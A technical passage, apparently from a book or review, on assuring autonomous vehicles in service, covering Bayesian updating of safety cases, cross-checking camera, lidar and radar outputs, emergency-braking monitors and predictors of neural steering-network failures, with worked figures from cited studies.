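Once the fleet is on the road, its records can strengthen or weaken the safety case. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in April 2024, where researchers and engineers discussed how to use such records. Participants had seen companies drive a certain distance with a safety driver and no crashes, then extrapolate to a longer distance without the driver. One crash undermines such an extrapolation, and the company may be tempted to argue that the crash doesn't count or that the next software version has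 fixed the cause.

One proposal was to treat the claims of a strong safety case as a *Bayesian prior*, an initial degree of belief that developers revise by the rules of probability as they see new evidence. In what the seminar called the "black box" approach, they could count only unwanted events at the level of the whole vehicle, such as collisions. In the "white box" approach, they could also check individual sub-claims, for example by recording component failures and broken assumptions. Here, both terms describe the monitoring rather than the driving software.

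Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how many miles vehicles must drive to show that they are safe enough when a developer counts only events. The target is the average death rate on US roads, roughly one per 100 million miles. A developer with no prior belief needs 275 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident of meeting it. A developer who is already 90 per cent confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million.

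The saving comes from the remaining 10 per cent of doubt. In the worst case, that 10 per cent is the probability that the vehicles' death rate is just over the target. Vehicles with that rate would have slightly less than an even chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while much safer ones would almost certainly do so. A clean record therefore cuts the doubt roughly in half, from 10 per cent to 5.

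By the same calculation, a developer who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs about 270 million miles, so the prior barely reduces the testing required. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the safety case justifies the 90 per cent, and there is no agreed way to turn a written argument into such a number. Bishop and colleagues warn that assessors often choose a prior for mathematical convenience and then reason correctly from a premise that they can't defend. Their method requires only partial beliefs from assessors, such as the 90 per cent above, and assumes the least favourable possibility consistent with those beliefs.

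Checking sub-claims gives developers more to learn from, because components fail far more often than vehicles crash. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through an example with an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A safeguard is supposed to switch off the neural network that estimates the aircraft's position when the network goes wrong. If the safeguard worked in s of t tests before deployment and in y of n cases in service, the updated estimate of its reliability is

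(s + y) / (t + n)

In an illustrative example, 24 successes in 32 tests give an estimate of 75 per cent, and adding 6 successes in 10 cases in service lowers it to 30/42, or about 71 per cent. Denney and Pai enter this new estimate into a model of how failures combine, along with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The calculated chance of running off the side of the runway rises by about half, although no aircraft has done so. If operators also let the emergency brakes act later, the risk rises to 15 times its original level.

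Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening *practical drift*. At a crossing, a developer might shrink the buffer zone around pedestrians to keep traffic moving, see no collisions and shrink it again. Counting collisions would expose the change very late.

An ordinary Bayesian update can respond slowly when the prior rests on a lot of data. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, study a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7 per cent. Ten more failures, even within a few seconds, would lower the rate only to 95.3 per cent under an ordinary update, a change that a safety manager would barely notice.

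Herd and Heinemann therefore deliberately depart from Bayes' rule. Their monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the cones in range. Frames without violations slowly raise confidence in the claim, whereas a violation lowers it immediately. In simulation, confidence dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and then gradually recovered. The result works as a warning signal, but not as the probability that the claim is true. The monitor also needs the cones' true positions, which were available only because the simulator supplied them. A car on the road would need a proxy for these positions as well.

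### Correlated readings and missing sub-claims

The Dagstuhl participants objected that measurements from the same car are often correlated, so counting them separately when updating sub-claims overstates the strength of the evidence. This objection applies to all these methods. At dusk, for example, the model's uncertainty may rise, the camera may miss more pedestrians and the predictions may get worse, all because there is less light.

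Suppose engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the detector has a certain defect. Three indicators then cross their thresholds, which each does five times as often when the defect is present as when it is absent. If the indicators are independent, the probability of the defect rises to 56 per cent. If they always cross together, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability is only about 5 per cent. Indicators are usually partly dependent, and engineers need a good deal of data to estimate how strongly.

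Frames without violations can mislead in the same way. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, but a car waiting at an empty crossing can record hundreds of nearly identical frames without a violation. Their method would count each group as new evidence for the claim. They leave this correlation for future work.

Troubitsyna and colleagues report a deeper objection, that safety belongs to the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component is a contradiction in terms. A component can have a detection rate, but whether that rate is safe depends on the rest of the car and on the street. The participants wanted engineers to attach metrics to requirements rather than to components, and considered it an unsolved problem to infer vehicle safety from component performance.

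If the car can hit a pedestrian only when at least one of the four sub-claims fails, the chance of a collision is at most the sum of the four failure rates, whether or not the failures are correlated. But this limit is usually far too high to be useful. If each sub-claim fails once in 1,000 encounters, the limit is four collisions in 1,000 encounters, while the earlier example allowed only one in a million. The real figure may be much lower, since many failures are harmless or another part of the car compensates for them, but showing this requires a model of how the parts interact. Herd and colleagues consider a single statistical model of the whole vehicle too fragile to rely on. They prefer separate models for each component, joined by the reasoning in the safety case, and have so far tested their method on one component at a time.

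The sum also assumes that the list of sub-claims is complete. A sum over Koopman's three sub-claims would leave out prediction errors like those in Tempe.

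## Checking perception modules against each other

When one detector misses a pedestrian, a detector using another sensor on the same car may still detect them. Comparing the two detectors' object lists can therefore expose some missed detections on a public road, where there is no list of the objects actually present. The comparison needs only the detectors' outputs.

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, MIT researchers Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) developed a general method based on such comparisons. They distinguish *fault detection*, deciding whether anything is wrong, from *fault identification*, working out what is wrong. Detection may be enough to stop the car, but identifying the fault could let it continue on its other sensors, and engineers would know which module to repair.

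### From failed tests to faulty modules

A *diagnostic test* compares two outputs, such as the object lists from the camera and the lidar. The software first limits both lists to objects that are in the area both sensors can see and within five metres of a drivable lane. If the lists contain different numbers of objects, the test for missed or imaginary objects fails. The software then pairs the nearest objects across the two lists. A second test fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart, and a third fails if a pair has different labels. Because the first test only compares counts, it passes when the camera misses a pedestrian and reports an imaginary one elsewhere, though the second test may then fail.

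A failed test doesn't show which list is wrong. Antonante and colleagues therefore draw a *diagnostic graph*, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail. The graph can also contain prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module is faulty if its output is faulty.

Suppose a car has camera, lidar and radar modules, with one test comparing each pair, and a pedestrian is in view of all three. Each test works properly unless both modules make the same mistake, in which case it passes.

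| What is wrong | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera misses the pedestrian | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar misses the pedestrian | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar misses the pedestrian | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar both miss | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All three miss | Pass | Pass | Pass |

When only one module is faulty, the pattern of comparison results shows which one. But if the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, the pattern is the same as for a faulty radar, and if all three miss the pedestrian, the comparisons show no disagreement.

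The deterministic method selects the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. If the first test passes and the other two fail, a faulty radar alone explains the failures, so the method identifies the radar as faulty.

A probabilistic method also considers how common each fault is. Suppose the camera misses 10 per cent of pedestrians, the lidar 5 per cent and the radar 2 per cent, all independently. The chance that only the radar misses is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 1.71 per cent. The chance that the camera and lidar miss while the radar doesn't is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.49 per cent. When the radar disagrees with the other two, it is therefore at fault with a probability of 78 per cent. If fog makes the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian 3 per cent of the time, with their separate miss rates unchanged, that probability drops to 37 per cent. If both then missed a pedestrian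 that the radar detected, a monitor that still treated the misses as independent would wrongly identify the radar as faulty.

For larger systems, Antonante and colleagues use a *factor graph*, which multiplies the probabilities attached to all the tests and prior rules, and then search for the most likely set of faults. They model the chance that a test passes as

P(pass) = ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ · (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ)

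where fᵢ is 1 if fault i is present and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the chance that the test catches the fault, and aᵢ is the chance of a false alarm. They estimate these chances from labelled examples. With d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, a test of two modules passes 9.5 per cent of the time if one is faulty and 1 per cent of the time if both are. For two detectors that miss the same pedestrian, this is the wrong way round, since matching errors make the test more likely to pass.

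The learned method is a *graph neural network*, a network that passes information along the links of a graph. Engineers train it on examples with known faults, and it predicts the faults directly from the test results.

### How many faults the tests can separate

The number of simultaneous faults that a set of tests can always identify has a limit, which Antonante and colleagues take from older research on faulty processors in multiprocessor computers. If each test compares two items and may pass when both are faulty, the largest number κ that the tests can always identify among N possible faults satisfies

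κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

Three modules with one possible fault each therefore allow only one fault to be identified, and identifying two takes at least five modules. Running more comparisons among the same three modules does not raise this limit. The number of identifiable faults, κ, also cannot exceed the number of tests that cover the least-tested fault. Finally, enough tests must link any group of suspects to items outside the group.

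### The Apollo experiments and a test on a real car

The 2022 experiments used version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator. The monitor compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and fusion modules in pairs, with three tests for each of the six pairs, or 18 in total. It had to detect 16 possible faults, three for each output and one for each module. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck and a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked truck. The table gives accuracy on 165 snapshots held back from training.

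| Method | Identifying all faults | Identifying module faults | Detecting any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor, by a fixed ranking | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything a failed test covers | 84.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was best at identifying faults overall, but it got only about 24 more of the 2,640 judgements right than the fixed ranking, which did better on module faults. The simplest method was better than the factor graph at detection alone, because the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Accuracy overstates how well every method performs when faults are rare, since a monitor that never reported a fault would usually be right. By stricter measures, about 85 per cent of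 the faults that the factor graph reported were real, and it found about 67 per cent of the faults that occurred.

In theory, the same 18 tests can always identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test is reliable. That limit falls to three if a test may pass when everything it covers is faulty, and to zero if it may pass whenever any fault is present. The smallest-set method achieved its 91 per cent under the last assumption, where identifying even a single fault is not guaranteed.

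In another scenario, a simulated deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera missed it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car, travelling at 8.43 metres per second, needed only 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor could not apply the brakes. The deer then moved out of the radar's view and into the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and lidar both missed it, and the alarm stopped because their lists matched.

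In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tried a similar comparison on a real car. They fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera network and a lidar network and compared the two networks' object lists inside a "safe zone" that grows with the car's speed. In a car park, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network found no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible whichever list was better, because the box was in the way. Aslam and colleagues describe this as a qualitative test and give no error rates.

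### The Munich monitor

A monitor can also have its own sensor and make its own braking decision, as in the older monitor/actuator pair. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for an experimental vehicle at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The main system has a roof-mounted lidar, cameras and radar. The roof lidar has a long range but can miss low or nearby objects because it has a blind area close to the car. The monitor covers this area with a low-mounted lidar at the front, runs on a small embedded computer and can apply the brakes.

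The monitor ignores everything outside a corridor, the area that the car's body will sweep along its planned path. In a bend the corners of the car don't follow the path of its centre, so the software traces all four and takes the outermost position at each point. The length depends on speed. The emergency part of the corridor extends to

s = v · τ + v² / (2a) + b

where v is the speed, τ the system's delay, a the available deceleration and b a safety buffer. At 30 kilometres an hour and 7.5 metres per second squared, the middle term is about 4.6 metres.

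The researchers tested the corridor in simulated drives at up to 30 kilometres an hour on straight roads and bends, with a post at the outer edge of the car's path. The new corridor detected the post in time to avoid every collision. A simpler parallelogram-shaped zone also detected every post, but too late to stop in 36 per cent of runs. A strip traced by the rear corners alone missed 58 per cent of the posts.

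Once an object is in the corridor, the monitor uses separate braking tests for position and timing. It can locate a new object before it can estimate the object's movement, so it first uses position. It brakes if the new object stays in the emergency zone for two scans, or at once if the object is very close and blocks enough of the corridor. After the monitor has a stable track, it predicts whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives. If so, and if braking can't wait any longer or needs all the available deceleration, the monitor brakes once these conditions hold for three scans in a row.

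Weaker evidence can add up. The monitor gives position and timing a score between 0 and 1 each, G and T, and combines them as

R = 1 − (1 − G)(1 − T)

The system brakes if R is at least 0.89 for two scans and it still predicts that the object will be in the way. Two scores of 0.7 give an R of 0.91, which is above the threshold, but two scores of 0.6 give only 0.84.

Pan and colleagues tested this rule in two sets of 200,000 simulated encounters, using simulated object tracks with added noise instead of lidar scans. When a vehicle ahead braked, the monitor commanded braking in 99.95 per cent of avoidable collisions. Only 18 of these encounters would have ended safely without braking, far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. When a pedestrian-sized target crossed the road, the monitor commanded braking in 75.8 per cent of avoidable collisions and in 1.12 per cent of encounters that needed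 none.

The 75.8 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only "avoidable" collisions, meaning those that braking could still have prevented when the target entered the corridor. Only 27 per cent of the crossing collisions were avoidable in this sense. The figure also counts brake commands, which came on average 0.35 seconds before impact. The simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to start working, and their force then built up gradually. At 15 kilometres an hour, a command that late would slow the car by only about 2 kilometres an hour before it hit somebody who stayed in its path. Pan and colleagues intend the monitor as a last resort and expect the main system to deal with most crossings earlier.

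### When modules fail together

The main objection to all these comparisons is *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several modules fail at once. If both detectors miss a pedestrian for the same reason, their lists agree and the test passes. How much protection a second detector adds depends on how often this happens. If each detector misses a share p of pedestrians and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss

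p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and their misses are uncorrelated, one pedestrian in 10,000 goes undetected by both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 60 in 10,000 do.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to classify small images and varied their training data, design and starting values. Even the most different networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but the individual networks then made more errors.

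One reply is to use different kinds of sensor. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that cameras, radar and lidar make different mistakes. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects cameras and lidar differently, since cameras tend to miss objects in it and lidar may report objects that aren't there.

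Gottschalk and colleagues found that simulated sensors with different views reduced the correlation but didn't remove it. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran a public camera detector and a public lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from real drives. The last column shows how many of the objects missed by at least one detector were missed by both. Comparing the two detectors can't reveal these shared misses because the detectors don't disagree.

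| Distance | Both detect | Only one detects | Neither detects | Share of misses hidden from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 18% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 37% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 72% |
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 50% |

If the misses were independent, about 21 per cent of all objects would be missed by both detectors, but the actual figure is 31 per cent. Some of the overlap occurs because both detectors often miss distant objects, but even within 10 metres joint misses are nearly twice as common as independence predicts. The counts include objects that pose no danger and may not hold for commercial detectors, but they suggest that comparing detectors works best for objects close to the car, where there is less time to react.

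Different sensors can also share faults that arise outside them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists vibration that shifts the sensors relative to each other and timing errors that put their data out of step. A comparison may then fail even though each detector is working properly, and a method that looks for a faulty detector will identify the wrong part as faulty. The Munich monitor also depends on the system it is checking for the planned path. If the car leaves that path, the monitor checks the wrong strip of road.

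Another approach is to check physical plausibility without machine learning, since even an unrecognised object reflects laser light. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out that identical copies of a program share its faults, so they pair a neural detector with a geometric algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles. The algorithm doesn't label obstacles, so the label changes that hid Herzberg's movement in Tempe would not have affected it.

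Engineers can also calculate what such an algorithm will detect. Bansal and colleagues give a simple example in which the algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least αx + β. With invented values of α = 0.004 and β = 2 centimetres, it detects a 10-centimetre obstacle up to 20 metres away. Ignoring any delay, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 15 metres per second, so engineers can set the car's speed limit accordingly. The guarantee holds only under stated conditions, and a lidar fault would still affect both methods.

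Perception outputs can also be checked for consistency over time, because a deer can't vanish from the middle of a road. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) had already shown that checks across time can increase the number of identifiable faults. In the Apollo experiments, linking two successive snapshots raised the highest precision for output faults (the share of reported faults that were real) from about 90 to 97 per cent, but the factor graph's overall accuracy rose only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. Remembering the radar detection could have kept the deer alarm going, but it wouldn't help with an object that every sensor misses from the start.

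All these approaches add cost. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor inside a single lidar detector, notes that extra sensors used only for monitoring aren't always worth their price in production vehicles.

### Deciding which output to trust

When two modules' object lists disagree, the car has to act before anyone knows which is right. A majority vote among three modules fails if two of them make the same mistake. A fixed ranking of sensors did well in the Apollo experiments, but it favors the higher-ranked sensor even when that sensor fails. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and comparing each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera data differ from it much more than the radar data do, the camera is more likely to be wrong. But correct data will also differ from the prediction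 when a pedestrian suddenly appears, so this evidence is weakest in some of the most dangerous cases.

The Munich design avoids the question because its monitor can only brake. The car stops if either system detects a reason to stop. Uber's test car in Tempe did not work this way.

The monitor also brakes needlessly. Suppose one crossing in 10,000 would end in an avoidable collision. At the rates in the Munich simulation, the monitor would brake needlessly about 150 times for each time it braked to avoid a real collision. The simulated targets all crossed close to when the car arrived, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower, but it would have to be much lower for passengers to accept it.

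A car can ignore some disagreements, such as one over a parked car behind a barrier, because they don't affect its plan. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a later MIT paper, presents a way to calculate whether a failure matters to the plan. When a monitor reports a perception failure, the software builds a plausible alternative scene, for instance one that includes the missing pedestrian, and compares the risk of the planned path in the two scenes. It triggers a safety manoeuvre only if the difference is large enough. On the NuPlan driving dataset, its F1 score was twice that of the best existing method. But the software builds the alternative scene only after a monitor raises an alarm, so it doesn't assess the risk to a pedestrian missed by every module.

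## Predicting the failures of neural driving software

PilotNet turns a camera image directly into a steering command and produces no object list for a monitor to compare with a lidar's. Since 2019, researchers have built monitors to predict when such a network is about to steer the car off the road. Nobody knows the correct steering angle for every new stretch of road, so these monitors have to rely on a proxy for steering error, such as how unfamiliar the camera image is.

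Most of the early experiments used Udacity's simulator, in which a car drives around a closed track at up to 30 miles an hour. The steering network was usually DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet. A failure meant the car left the road or hit something.

### Unfamiliar images

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented SelfOracle, the failure predictor that Naziri and Stocco later compared with Foresee. SelfOracle reads only the camera images. Its central part is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it on normal driving, in this case in sunshine, so it rebuilds a sunny road well and a dark road in heavy rain badly. The monitor then calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between each of the n pixel values xᵢ and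 its rebuilt version x′ᵢ:

e = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

To set a threshold above which an error is too large, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for skewed positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. They chose the threshold so that only a small, fixed share of normal errors, such as 5 per cent, would exceed it. On the track, SelfOracle compares the threshold with the average error of the last few images, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

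They tested SelfOracle on three steering networks and three tracks, in sunshine and in seven harder conditions that combined darkness, rain, snow and fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came in the window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table gives the results for the autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the looser setting.

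| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of windows | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% of windows | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent alongside the 77 per cent, but in the detailed results the corresponding false-alarm rate is 4.6 per cent.

SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well when it had to raise the alarm six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana warn that their test design may partly explain this. The simulated weather worsened gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. Images would not change gradually like this before a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van.

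### What a low rate means over a full day

A false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent may sound tolerable. But a car that drives for eight hours passes through

8 × 3,600 / 3 = 9,600

windows of three seconds. At 4.6 per cent, SelfOracle would raise about 440 false alarms in that time, or one every 65 seconds. (The true number would be somewhat lower, because the study counted an unbroken run of false alarms as one.) At the stricter setting it would raise about 19 in sunshine, one every 25 minutes, but around 500 on a day of bad weather that the car handles safely.

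Real failures are much rarer than this, so almost every alarm would be false. Suppose the network heads off the road once in 1,000 hours of driving, or 1.2 million windows. At the stricter setting, SelfOracle would raise about 2,400 false alarms in sunshine and have a 56 per cent chance of predicting the one failure, so only about one alarm in 4,300 would be correct.

To cut false alarms to one a day, SelfOracle would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent. Stocco and Calzana found that at settings stricter than 1 per cent, the detection rate also fell close to zero, which made the predictor useless.

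A car that braked for each of the 19 alarms would be unusable. An analyst could review 19 short recordings in an afternoon, but a fleet of 1,000 cars would produce 19,000 a day. At that scale, the monitor would be useful mainly for ranking recordings, so that analysts could start with the highest scores.

### Looking inside the network

SelfOracle has no access to the steering network, which limits the failures it can predict. A badly trained network may leave the road in bright sunshine, on images that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

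*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with attention maps. For every pixel, the monitor calculates how much a small change in that pixel would change the steering angle. A single map is noisy, so the monitor adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. In normal driving, the high values cluster along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, some of them may move to the background. ThirdEye reduces each map to a score by taking its average brightness, its change since the previous map, or its reconstruction error in an autoencoder trained on normal maps. It sets a threshold for this score as SelfOracle does. In the original experiments, ThirdEye predicted up to 98 per cent of more than 350 failures in Udacity's simulator, up to three seconds ahead.

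Uncertainty monitors, which use ensembles or dropout, also need more than the images. For steering, they measure how far the angles from the different networks or runs are spread out. If O₁ to O_M are the M steering angles and Ō is their average, the score is

u = √[(1/M) Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Ō)²]

If five networks give angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, the spread is about 0.6 degrees. If they give −10, 2, 5, 6 and 12 degrees, the spread is 7.3 degrees, and at least some of the networks must be wrong.

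In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared all these monitors on 265 failures in the same simulator. Bad weather caused some of the failures. The others occurred in sunny weather, with a steering network that researchers had deliberately made faulty by spoiling its training. The percentages below are averages for predictions one, two and three seconds ahead, and precision is the share of alarms that preceded a failure.

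| Monitor | Extreme weather predicted | Milder weather predicted | Faulty networks predicted | Precision overall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% | Over 100 times the ensembles' |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 17.7 ms |

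SelfOracle was good at predicting failures caused by the weather but much worse at predicting those caused by a faulty network. ThirdEye predicted nearly all failures of faulty networks, but three-quarters of its alarms were false and it was far too slow for a small on-board computer. All the monitors did worse when predicting failures further ahead. The detection rate of the ensemble of five fell from 100 per cent one second before the failure to 84 per cent three seconds before it, and SelfOracle's fell from 94 to 64 per cent.

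The ensembles' results probably look better than they should. Grewal and colleagues trained their own healthy networks and ran them on existing recordings of drives by other networks. In the faulty-network tests, the ensembles may therefore have reacted to strange views from a car that was already drifting out of its lane, rather than to the fault. Grewal and colleagues set the ensembles' threshold so that false alarms should occur in 0.1 per cent of one-second windows, or about 29 times in eight hours of driving. ThirdEye's threshold of 5 per cent would give about 1,440 false alarms in the same time.

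### Mirroring the road

*MarMot* bases its monitor on an idea from software testing. Testers who don't know the correct output for an input may still know how the output should change when they alter the input. For example, if a lane-keeping network steers 5 degrees left on a camera image, it should steer 5 degrees right on the mirror image.

MarMot mirrors the current image while the car drives, runs the steering network on the result, and never sends this second answer to the wheels. With s as the steering angle for the real image and s′ for the mirrored one, the score is

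u = |−s − s′|

If the network steers 5 degrees left on the real image but only 1 degree right on the mirrored one, the score is 4. MarMot smooths the scores over the last ten images and raises an alarm when the result is more than 10 per cent above the highest value from a set of normal laps. Four other checks slightly darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it. In each case, the steering should stay almost the same.

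The researchers tested these checks on recordings from Udacity's simulator and from a small physical robot, a LeoRover, which followed lanes of coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second. They made the robot fail by corrupting its camera images, disturbing its surroundings (with a torch or an obstacle, for example) and giving it faulty networks. The ranges below cover the robot's two circuits.

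| Failures predicted | Robot, corrupted images | Robot, disturbed surroundings | Robot, faulty networks | Simulator, weather and darkness | Simulator, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror check | 35–65% | 44–56% | 100% | 54% | 43% |
| MarMot, contrast check | 4–6% | 22–33% | 77% | 17% | 88% |
| SelfOracle | 9–10% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31–37% | 11% | 33–53% | 26% | 22% |

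No monitor was best in every setting. With the same type of autoencoder, SelfOracle predicted every weather failure in the simulator but hardly any failure on the robot. The ensemble predicted only 22 per cent of the faulty-network failures in the simulator, compared with more than 90 per cent in the later comparison by Grewal and colleagues. The two studies used different thresholds and different ensembles. In MarMot's tests, each ensemble consisted of networks with the same fault as the driving network, which is closer to what a developer with an undiscovered defect would have.

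The warning time depended on the cause of the failure. With a faulty network, the robot typically drove for 20 to 40 seconds before it left the lane, and MarMot predicted these failures almost as well when the alarm had to come four seconds ahead. Corrupted images usually made the robot leave the lane within five to seven seconds, and every monitor did much worse if it needed even one or two of those seconds to react.

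The mirror check needs only one extra run of the steering network for each image. On the robot's own computer, it finished within the tenth of a second between images. The ensemble took slightly longer than that, and dropout took 0.175 seconds.

MarMot's false-alarm rates are per lap, so they are not directly comparable with SelfOracle's rates per window. On the robot's second circuit, the mirror check raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of normal laps. That was three laps in about 14 minutes of driving, which at the same rate would be roughly 100 false alarms in eight hours. In the simulator, both checks in the table raised false alarms on 20 per cent of normal laps.

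### EvoEye: combining signals from every module

These early monitors were applied to a steering network on an empty track. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors a complete driving system, Apollo, in traffic. Apollo ran in the Carla simulator with its own perception modules, so the monitor had to work with their errors.

EvoEye's monitor reads four observability points: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned trajectory and the control commands. A small network turns each of these into a fixed-length list of numbers. The number of objects changes from moment to moment, so the monitor encodes each object separately and combines the results, using weights learned in training to emphasize the objects that matter more. Another network merges the four lists, and a third tracks changes over the last ten frames. The output is a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision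 within three seconds.

Unlike SelfOracle, which learns only from normal driving, EvoEye also learns from crashes. Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo through randomly chosen traffic situations and labelled a frame unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. One situation was on a highway with six other vehicles, some of which cut in or braked suddenly. The other was at a junction without protected turns, where five vehicles turned or drove across Apollo's path.

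They then searched the simulator for the monitor's blind spots. The search scores every run x by the monitor's average error,

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ |sᵢ − yᵢ|

where sᵢ is the risk score for frame i and yᵢ is 1 if the frame was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. A missed collision raises f, and so does a false alarm. The search picks an earlier run at random and looks at the runs most similar to it, with nearly the same speeds, positions and timings. It then either tries another variation nearby or jumps to a random new situation. The probability of staying nearby is

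p = 0.15 + 0.70 · V, with V = ½(μ + 2σ)(1 − D)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in that neighbourhood and D rises towards 1 as the search tries more runs there. With a mean error of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a D of 0.25, V is 0.3 and the search stays nearby 36 per cent of the time. After every ten new runs, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors. Cheng and colleagues did this five times, which added only 50 runs. All of this happens before deployment, and the monitor doesn't change on the road.

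EvoEye was compared with time to collision, the minimum distances of RSS and a version of SelfOracle adapted to Apollo's camera images. Every threshold was set to give false alarms in about 5 per cent of safe frames.

| Monitor | Highway: unsafe frames flagged | Highway: precision | Junction: unsafe frames flagged | Junction: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 21.6% | 32.5% |
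| RSS | 31.8% | 15.9% | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| EvoEye before the search | 47.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 56.3% |
| EvoEye after the search | 53.9% | 23.5% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

EvoEye was clearly better than the older methods, but on the highway more than three-quarters of the frames it flagged were safe, even though a quarter of the test runs ended in a collision. Real traffic has far fewer collisions, so its precision there would be much lower. At a stricter target of 1 per cent, EvoEye flagged 22 per cent of unsafe frames on the highway and 56 per cent at the junction. The time-to-collision measure flagged none on the highway and 1.6 per cent at the junction.

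The search accounts for only part of the gain shown in the table. Fifty extra runs chosen at random raised the highway figure from 47.0 to 51.2 per cent, and the search added less than three points to that. It helped more with the collisions that the first version of the monitor had missed. On the highway, the share of unsafe frames flagged in those collisions rose from 25 to 40 per cent with the search, compared with 28.5 per cent with random runs.

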